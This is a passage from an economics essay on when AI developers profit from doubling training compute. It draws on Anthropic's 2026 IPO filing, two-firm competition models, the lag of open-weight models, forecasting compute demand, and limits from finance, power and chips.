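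His argument against going to 70% also holds up well. At v = 1, the extra training would raise the price by 9%, but the company would have only $30 billion of compute left to serve customers, and revenue would fall from $150 billion to $98 billion. Revenue would stay at $150 billion only if v were about 5.8.

Amodei's 50% share fits his other claim, that ten times the spending makes a model worth about ten times as much, because both require gv to be 1. Their agreement isn't independent evidence, since he chose round numbers for both. Logarithmic returns alone wouldn't keep the share near 50%. On the logarithmic curve from the first section, with v = 1, the best share would fall from 22% to 9% over ten doublings of training compute. The share stays constant only if value grows fast enough with capability to cancel the flattening of the curve.

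The formula makes strong assumptions. It covers a single period, in which the company trains a model and immediately sells it, and it assumes that customers will buy everything the company can serve. It also assumes that a better model takes no more compute to run. If doubling training compute makes the model 41% larger, the same chips can serve only 71% as much, and a 20% price rise doesn't make up for that. Training the larger model would then lower revenue unless v were above 1.9.

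Anthropic's IPO filing shows how far a real company can be from this model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude, up from at least 52% a year earlier. No more than 27% went to serving paying customers. In this model, 66% would be the best share only if v were about 7.5.

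Anthropic probably gave up some revenue to devote such a high share to research, since the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the filing's statement that "customer demand exceeds available compute". That makes sense if Anthropic expects its next models to serve a much larger business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and the one-period formula leaves out such growth. The research share also includes work that Claude does for Anthropic's own staff, which isn't training.

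### What the accounts of AI companies imply

Company accounts can show how high v would have to be for a doubling to pay, but not what v is. V is a company's revenue minus the cost of serving customers, and K is its spending on research compute.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that in the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company's revenue from all its products was about $6 billion and the compute to serve customers cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

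| | V | K | V/K | v needed for a doubling to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.8bn | $4.1bn | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $13.9bn | $5.9bn | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| The same, after partner fees and marketing | $10.8bn | $5.9bn | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic, first-half 2026 earnings against 2025 training | $13.9bn | $4.1bn | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | $2bn | $5bn | 0.4 | 6.9 |

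The v needed at Anthropic fell from 6.5 to about 2 within a year. Much of that drop came from the timing of its compute purchases and had little to do with the return on training. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had bought its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand jumped, revenue rose much faster than costs. Revenue per dollar of compute went from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that judged its next run by the 2025 figures would have been far too cautious, and one that relies on the 2026 figures could overspend if demand slows.

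The choice of K matters almost as much. Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 mostly went toward models it would sell later, while the models it was selling at the time came from earlier, cheaper research. Comparing earnings with that earlier cost lowers the required v to 1.4. A developer needs a forecast of what the next model will earn, which past accounts don't provide.

The GPT-5 figure overstates the cost relevant to the rule, because the $5 billion covers staff as well as compute, and doubling compute doesn't double the number of staff. But it also overstates GPT-5's sales, because it counts everything OpenAI sold, including older models. Sevilla and colleagues add that a model can be a good investment without recovering its cost, because it may attract customers and investors, and the research behind it helps with later models.

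Anthropic's third-quarter accounts can mislead about the return on compute, because the result depends on the period compared. The Tribune's figures show that compute spending rose 4.8-fold from a year earlier, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 12-fold, which would suggest strongly increasing returns. But revenue rose only 47% from the second quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the second-quarter figure of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute is right, compute spending rose by nearly 80% over the same three months, and each additional dollar of compute came with only about $1.24 of additional revenue.

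Like OpenAI's totals, these figures don't isolate the return to training, and the models Anthropic was training in the third quarter had not yet generated any revenue. The quarterly comparison also reflects higher compute prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than under its multi-year contracts.

The rule should account for that price difference, because K is the cost of the next unit of compute, not the average cost of the compute the company already has. If a developer had to pay 50% more for the added compute than for its existing compute, the V/K needed to justify doubling at v = 1 would rise from 5 to 7.5.

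### Costs and alternatives the rule leaves out

The rule ignores staff, offices and marketing. This is right for costs the developer would pay anyway, since they don't affect whether the doubling is worthwhile, though they can make the company unprofitable overall. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that, besides compute, running OpenAI's products during GPT-5's four months cost about $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal and office expenses. Those costs used up nearly all of the $2 billion left after serving customers. If they grew in proportion to revenue, V would be close to zero and no doubling could pay for itself. Sevilla and colleagues expect marketing, at least, to grow more slowly than revenue.

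V also depends on how long people pay for the model. At $0.5 billion a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover its $5 billion, but it replaced GPT-5 after four, under pressure from rivals. At v = 1, GPT-5 would have had to earn $25 billion to justify doubling a $5 billion budget, which would take more than four years at that rate. Developers also pay for training before the model earns anything. If a developer needs a 20% return and waits a year for the earnings, the V/K needed at v = 1 rises from 5 to 6.

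Falling prices can make it worth waiting to double compute. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the extra K will cost a third less in a year, and at v = 1 a model would need to earn only 3.4 times today's K. In Amodei's example, a successor trained a year later at those prices would need a v of about 2.0 instead of 2.3. But a developer that waits gives up whatever the better model would have earned in the meantime, and Anthropic's short-term contracts show that compute doesn't always get cheaper for a company that needs it quickly.

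The cost of running models is also falling, which raises V if the developer keeps its prices up, but developers often lower them. Tom's Hardware reports that a task costs about 40% less with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because of a lower price, while Anthropic says it kept its margins. If customers pay 40% less per task and the margin stays the same, the new model has to handle 67% more tasks to earn as much as the old one.

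The rule also compares doubling only with doing nothing, but the same money might earn more elsewhere. In Amodei's example, $1 billion of compute for serving customers brings in $4 billion. If the company is turning away customers who would pay the same price, another $1 billion of serving compute would add $3 billion to profit. Doubling the $1 billion training run would add only $2 billion even at v = 3.8, where earnings double. Training would be the better use only if v were above about 4.6.

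This advantage lasts only while customers are waiting, and a company can't always plan for it. Amodei told Patel that a developer has to order compute a year or two ahead and risks bankruptcy if it orders far too much, and that demand then largely determines how much is left for research. If demand is higher than expected, the company makes more profit but has less compute for training, and if demand is lower, it has plenty of compute for training but loses money. A developer may therefore double its training compute because it has chips that no customer is paying for, and the extra training then costs it much less than K.

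## Rivals, short-lived leads and uncertain demand

The break-even rule leaves out competition and uncertainty about what a developer's next model will earn. Customers can switch to a competitor, and a developer has to order compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. Both problems can lead it to spend more or less on compute than the gain in capability is worth to society.

### When neither firm dares to stop

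Imagine two developers, A and B, whose customers will spend $40 billion in total, after the cost of serving them, over the life of one generation of models. Each developer plans a $5 billion training run. If their models are equally good, each earns $20 billion and makes a profit of $15 billion. Suppose that doubling compute makes a model 20% better, and that the better model attracts 70% of the spending. The profits are then:

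| | B spends $5bn | B spends $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| A spends $5bn | A $15bn, B $15bn | A $7bn, B $18bn |
| A spends $10bn | A $18bn, B $7bn | A $10bn, B $10bn |

A and B each make $3 billion more by doubling, whatever the other does. So both double, neither gains any market share, and each makes $5 billion less than if both had held back. If either returned to the smaller run alone, its profit would fall from $10 billion to $7 billion.

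Without the rivalry, neither doubling would have been worthwhile. Each firm earns four times what its compute costs, and at v = 1 it would need to earn five times that cost to break even on doubling. Even if better models raised total spending by 20%, each firm's profit would fall from $15 billion to $14 billion. Together, the firms would have spent an extra $10 billion to create $8 billion of extra value, although one larger run could have produced a better model for everybody at half the cost.

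The incentive to double depends on how many customers a better model attracts. In this example, doubling pays only if it wins at least 12.5 percentage points of market share. If the better model drew 69% more business than its rival, as a 10-point lead did in the developer-traffic data for late 2025, the firm would gain $5.1 billion, just enough to pay for the doubling. If it drew only 20% more, the figure for October 2026, the firm would gain $1.8 billion, and both firms would keep the smaller run.

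### Why a larger market may not bring in more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton (1991) explained how such spending can limit the number of firms in an industry. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Economists call sunk costs exogenous when technology sets them, as with the price of the smallest efficient factory, and endogenous when firms choose them, as with spending on advertising or research.

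Suppose first that sunk costs are exogenous and that N identical firms share total sales of S. In the Cournot model, a standard model of competition in which each firm chooses how much to produce, each firm sells S/N and keeps a margin of 1/N, so it earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost, F. New firms enter until S/N² = F. This gives N = √(S/F), so a market 100 times as large supports 10 times as many firms.

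Endogenous costs don't stay fixed as the market grows. A larger market increases the reward for having a better product, so every firm spends more on quality, and a newcomer has to match that spending. Suppose that the cost of quality rises as the power β of quality, where quality means what customers will pay for the product. In the same Cournot model, each firm's best level of spending on quality is 2S(N − 1)²/(βN³). Firms stop entering when this equals S/N², which gives

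(N − 1)²/N = β/2

Market size, S, has dropped out. A market 100 times as large supports the same number of firms, each spending 100 times as much.

For AI, if what customers will pay grows as the power gv of compute, then β = 1/(gv). With g = 0.263, the formula gives these results:

| v | Most firms that can avoid a loss | Margin before training compute | Training compute as a share of revenue | Profit as a share of revenue |
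|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 39% | 11% |

These figures are illustrative, since real developers differ in their costs and products. They still show that the more customers value capability, the fewer developers can afford to compete.

Evidence from other industries supports the theory. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that market growth reduced the minimum level of concentration faster where sunk costs were exogenous. In the soft drink industry, sunk costs are endogenous. According to *Coke & Pepsi*, a business case study, both companies began spending much more on advertising in the mid-1970s. Their combined market share rose from 54.4% in 1970 to 73.2% by 1995. They gained this share from smaller companies, which didn't sell enough to cover the cost of similar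 advertising.

### Whether a few firms can stay profitable

Amodei also expects only a few AI developers to survive, but he thinks they can make money. He told Patel that the industry will probably resemble cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" companies, because entering takes enormous capital and unusual skill, and a newcomer would lower the profits that attracted it. He cited Cournot competition, in which margins don't fall to zero when there are only three firms.

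He also thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding, so customers won't all move to whichever is slightly ahead. In the two-firm example, if a 20% better model won only 60% of spending instead of 70%, doubling compute would bring in an extra $4 billion but cost $5 billion, so neither firm would do it.

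Patel objected that the three leading companies were losing money. A developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so he thought a developer that stopped training would keep its margin for only a couple of months. Amodei replied that margins on serving customers were already high. He said the losses came from rising training costs, which would eventually level off because compute can't keep growing faster than the economy.

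Amodei's claim about margins is plausible, but high margins don't guarantee much profit. In the first row of the table above, firms keep 20% of revenue after serving customers but only 3% after training. Amodei himself raised a possible exception, that the skill protecting today's developers may stop being scarce if AI models become able to build other models without much human help.

Limited computing capacity could also help protect margins. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a few developers that compete on price and research within the limits of their computing clusters. A developer with no spare chips gains little by undercutting its rivals, because it couldn't serve the customers it won.

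More competition can lead to less compute. *Power Couple?* (2026), which models AI developers and their electricity supply, finds that a dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand compute, and that competition weakens this incentive. In the Cournot model above, each firm spends more on quality when a third firm joins the first two, but less with each additional firm after that.

### Why a lead in prediction may fade

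A lead brings in extra revenue only while it lasts. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the advantage of having more compute. They compare two developers that both start with a $1,000 training budget, enough for about 10^20 operations. The leader increases its budget about 3.57-fold a year, while the "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000.

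Both benefit equally from chips that do 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and methods that become 2.8 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.9-fold for the meek developer. Each model's loss follows a version of the Chinchilla formula,

L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

where 1.7 is the irreducible loss. The reducible losses come out as follows:

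| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1m | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.166 |
| 10 | $340m | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 14 | $55bn | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. The leader's loss can't fall below the irreducible loss, so its lead can't exceed the meek model's reducible loss. In year 10, even infinite compute would give it a lead of only 0.102.

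This result depends on shared progress as well as diminishing returns. If only the leader got better chips and methods, the meek model's reducible loss would stay at 0.850 and the gap would grow towards that figure. A developer that keeps its methods secret could therefore hold a lead for much longer.

The gap in usefulness can also grow while the gap in loss shrinks. The meek model's reducible loss is 1.8 times the leader's in year 3, 7 times in year 10 and 16 times in year 14. If capability is the reciprocal of reducible loss, the leader's advantage never stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several right answers in a row.

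They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens in year 3 and 65 in year 14, which is five times as much text but still only a short paragraph. People would need more text than an ideal observer.

The biggest uncertainty is whether models will keep learning from a fixed source. The argument depends on every developer training models to predict the same human text, so that all of them approach the same floor on prediction error. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and model-generated data change what models learn, and aren't sure their result holds there. In a direct contest, such as a game, a small difference in skill can also decide who wins, so a developer with fast-growing compute might keep extending its lead. Leading developers now use far more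 compute for reinforcement learning than they did when they introduced reasoning models, so the convergence result may apply to a shrinking part of their work.

The paper's own data are mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, but models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, stayed about as far behind or fell further behind. A customer may therefore be able to buy near-frontier performance cheaply even if a small developer can't afford to train a model that good.

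### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best ones had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For the new estimate, Epoch counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the estimate rises to six months.

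The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026. These estimates show neither the steady convergence that Gundlach and colleagues predict nor leading developers pulling away from their followers.

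The followers manage this with much less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay argues that training on a stronger model's outputs could make a follower several times as efficient, but that this probably wouldn't overcome a tenfold disadvantage. Copying published methods helps less, because the leaders can use them too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving.

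If each doubling of compute adds 3 to 4 points to the ECI, and the best score rises 14 points a year, a doubling keeps a model ahead of improving rivals for only about three months longer. In the two-firm example, winning 70% of spending was worth an extra $8 billion over a model's life. If that life were a year and the rival caught up after three months, the gain would be about $2 billion, less than the $5 billion cost of the doubling.

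A follower can also take revenue without catching up, because customers don't need the best model for every job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

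### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Even a developer with a secure lead has to order compute a year or two ahead, so it has to guess how much customers will buy. Amodei gave Patel an example based on Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

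A company that trusted this trend might order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, which would come to $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said that if revenue were even $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would be short by $200 billion a year before paying any staff. How dangerous that is depends on what revenue does next:

| Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Growth afterwards | Time until revenue covers compute | Total shortfall |
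|---|---|---|---|
| $800bn | 10 times a year | 5 weeks | $10bn |
| $800bn | None | Never | $1tn over five years |
| $250bn | 5 times a year | 10 months | $400bn |
| $100bn | 10 times a year | 12 months | $610bn |

If growth continued, the company would need to borrow only about $10 billion to survive the $800 billion case. Amodei's warning is more convincing for the third and fourth rows, where a fast-growing company could be right about the technology and still run out of money. In the third row, revenue grows fivefold a year from the start of 2026 instead of tenfold. In the fourth, it reaches each level a year later than expected.

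The company in this example is unusually fragile because it plans to spend all its revenue on compute. In Amodei's other example, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of compute, and could still pay for it if revenue fell a third short. It could therefore cover the bill with $800 billion of revenue, but not with $250 billion.

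Ordering too little also has a cost. In the same example, each dollar of compute for serving customers brings in $3 if there is demand for it. If bankruptcy weren't a risk, the company should keep buying as long as the chance of using the next dollar's worth is more than one in three, which means buying more than the median forecast calls for.

Patel argued that Amodei's cautious spending on compute didn't fit his belief that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive within one to three years. Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a country, since people earn about $50 trillion a year in wages. The geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI if existing companies were slow to hire them. To Patel, Amodei's spending seemed consistent with believing that trillions of dollars of value were still ten years away.

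Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in revenue. Even if AI invented cures for diseases, companies would still have to test and manufacture them, and Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. He thought trillions of dollars of revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five. He added that the industry was on course to spend trillions a year on compute by 2028 or 2029, though no single company could safely order that much.

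An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose demand is equally likely to be enormous or only $250 billion. If it is enormous, each dollar of compute brings in $3.

| Compute ordered | Profit if demand is enormous | Profit if demand is $250bn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $600bn | −$50bn | $275bn |
| $1tn | $2,000bn | −$750bn | $625bn |

The larger order is better by $350 billion on average, which supports Patel's argument. But it bankrupts the company half the time. If bankruptcy also destroyed more than $700 billion of future profits, the smaller order would be better.

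Rivalry makes it harder to judge whether more compute is worth buying. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than $300 billion, and Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. Anthropic turned out to be short of compute in 2026.

Risk also discourages new competitors. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck calculates that the full risk-adjusted cost of entering a market can be far larger than the money a firm sinks into it. A newcomer to AI has to commit to compute without an established developer's revenue to cover the losses from a bad forecast.

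### Benefits and harms to everyone else

A developer may also spend too little because it keeps only part of the value its models create. Under the break-even rule at v = 1, doubling compute is worthwhile for a developer only if it earns at least five times what its compute costs. If it receives a fifth of the total value, doubling is worthwhile for society once its earnings match its compute cost. A developer earning three times that cost would therefore lose money by doubling, even though society would gain.

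Epoch AI's GATE model tries to estimate how much the whole world should invest in AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project committed $500 billion.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of the tasks that people do for pay, and allows developers to run more copies of it as "digital workers". This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner, who in the basic version knows the future perfectly, chooses investment to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

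The $25 trillion figure comes mainly from the size of the possible benefit. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. As a rough illustration, if full automation were worth that much annually, spending $25 trillion to bring it forward by six months would break even. The planner therefore invests heavily before AI has produced much.

GATE's builders don't take the number literally. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, describes an earlier version of the result, 20% of world output, as unrealistic. One reason is that the model lets software replace all human labour, although many jobs would also need robots. Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and advise using the model for broad lessons, not precise predictions.

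Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons why real investment might be lower than in their model. Assuming that investors overlook some of the benefits that research brings to others barely changed the model's first-year investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could automate at most 30% of tasks lowered it to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. They couldn't fully explain the remaining gap between the model and reality, but they took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

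That evidence is a weak guide to what any company should spend. Erdil and colleagues used a single planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete. But the planner can't go bankrupt, never trains a second model just to match a rival's, and counts benefits that no developer could charge for. Even if the result is right about the value of AI to the world, a developer that followed it could be ruined.

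GATE also leaves out most harms to people who neither build nor buy AI. It includes limits on energy and the heat that computers release, but its optional setting for effects on others covers only the benefits of research. Potlogea and Ho say these benefits must be weighed against the harms of AI development. Such harms could include carbon emissions, which *Power Couple?* examines, or the misuse of a more capable model.

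Even a small risk can matter at this scale. If a $10 billion doubling raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would be another $10 billion, so the doubling would cost society $20 billion. At v = 1, the smaller model would then have to create value worth ten times its compute, instead of five, for the doubling to be worthwhile for society. The developer would still compare only its own earnings with the $10 billion it paid.

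## How long the doublings can continue

If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, a developer makes steady progress only by doubling compute at a steady pace. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year. If growth slows to 1.5-fold, compute doubles only log2(1.5) = 0.58 times a year, and each doubling takes more than 20 months instead of 6. In the illustration where each doubling raises capability by 20%, capability would then rise by 11% a year instead of 44%, and would take 6.5 years to double instead of 1.9.

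Both growth rates are realistic. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, a developer with a flat budget would still get about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before.

Better methods soften the slowdown, because they add doublings of effective compute that don't depend on buying chips:

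| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings of effective compute a year, if compute grows 4× | If compute grows 1.5× | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 | 71% |
| 3× | 3.6 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 6× | 4.6 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 10× | 5.3 | 3.9 | 27% |

Methods would have to become 8 times as efficient each year, instead of 3 times, to fully cancel the slowdown in the second row. They might well improve more slowly instead, because researchers need compute to test new methods and some methods help only at larger scale.

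### What the companies have spent

Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Computing power grows faster than spending, because newer chips do more for the same money. OpenAI tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold each year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

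Worldwide capacity is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Counting operations may miss some of the improvement, since the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

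Outsiders can compare these estimates with the accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October. A company files this document before selling shares to the American public, and US rules require it to include audited accounts for past full years. Figures for part of a year usually aren't audited. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the regulator doesn't vouch for the filing's accuracy. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and hasn't yet published anything comparable.

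| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | $433m | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | $1.59 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | $18.8bn | $0.57 |

The annual revenue figures come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the 2025 compute figure comes from Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives both figures for 2026.

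Anthropic's revenue covered about a tenth of its compute bill in 2023 and more than all of it in 2026. Staff and other costs still left it with an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue has grown faster than compute spending so far, which has made each doubling easier to pay for. If revenue growth falls below fourfold a year, compute spending can't keep growing fourfold for long without outside money.

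### Paying for the next doubling

If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would total about $100 billion in the four quarters after September 2026. CNN Chile reports that by that September Anthropic had already signed contracts that require it to pay $69.8 billion over those four quarters, almost all of it for compute. If Anthropic bought nothing more, its quarterly spending would still grow roughly 2.4-fold over the year.

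Anthropic's contracts total about $895 billion, of which $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030. At the end of September it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Together these come to about $240 billion before fees, just over half of what Anthropic must pay by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Many of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the chips, so it can't simply cut its spending if customers buy less than it expects.

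Some of the outside money comes from Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, Daily Sabah reports. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's. A supplier that is also a shareholder has a strong reason to keep financing its customer, but if demand for AI fell short, it would lose both sales and the value of its investment.

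The large technology companies that own most of the chips face similar financial pressure. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that they would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still not meet demand. Their investment has been growing by about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI found that by the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together were on course to invest more cash than their operations brought in. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

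Investors had become less eager by the autumn. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide selloff in AI and technology shares, higher borrowing costs, and doubts that trillions of dollars of spending would pay off quickly enough. At the time, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had called the investment a bet on uncertain returns.

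In August, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study to argue that finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's listing supports that view. The company sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But investors who want shares in the first frontier AI company to list may be less keen to lend hundreds of billions of dollars a year for data centres.

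### Power and chips

Electricity limits how many chips a company can run, but newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI had to triple its electrical capacity each year to quadruple its computing power, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If its electrical capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year and chips kept improving at that rate, its computing power would double each year instead of quadrupling.

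OpenAI forecasts that its capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, down from the earlier tripling. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so the extra 10 gigawatts would cost around $385 billion. A developer can therefore run short of money for data centres before it runs short of electricity.

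The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. AI's total power demand will be harder to keep doubling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's. From 30 gigawatts, for example, four doublings would bring it to 480, about the average electricity consumption of the United States.

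In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that scaling could continue until 2030, when a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. They considered limits on power, chips, data and communication delays between chips, and found that power and chips were the tightest. A run of that size would use 400 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, the largest run known from 2025. To reach it by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about threefold (1.6 doublings) a year. Even this optimistic estimate implies slower growth than the fivefold a year that training compute has averaged since 2020.

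According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, caused the 2025 chip shortage, rather than a lack of processors. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. By the break-even rule, a developer that paid that much more for its added compute would need 30% more earnings to justify a doubling.

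Leading developers can increase their compute faster than chip production grows for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. They would have about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years.

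The two companies could not keep doubling their compute twice a year for as long if worldwide compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been rising. Their share would then double in about 18 months and reach 100% in about three and a half years. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because Google, Meta and many others need chips too. Once their share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, or 1.3 doublings a year instead of 2.

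### Moving compute away from text

Developers may move compute away from pre-training as a shortage of new text makes it less worthwhile. In his discussion with readers, Ord suggests dividing compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in proportion to how much doubling each improves the model, perhaps in a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2. He expects pre-training's share to fall as high-quality text runs out. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that text, but it works best on tasks with answers that a program can check. Ord therefore thinks that recent benchmark gains exaggerate models' improvement at other tasks, as Tremlett and Ord record. If he is right, benchmark scores could keep rising steadily with compute while gains in ordinary work shrink.

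### The size of the economy

Worldwide AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI also estimates that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of national output in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

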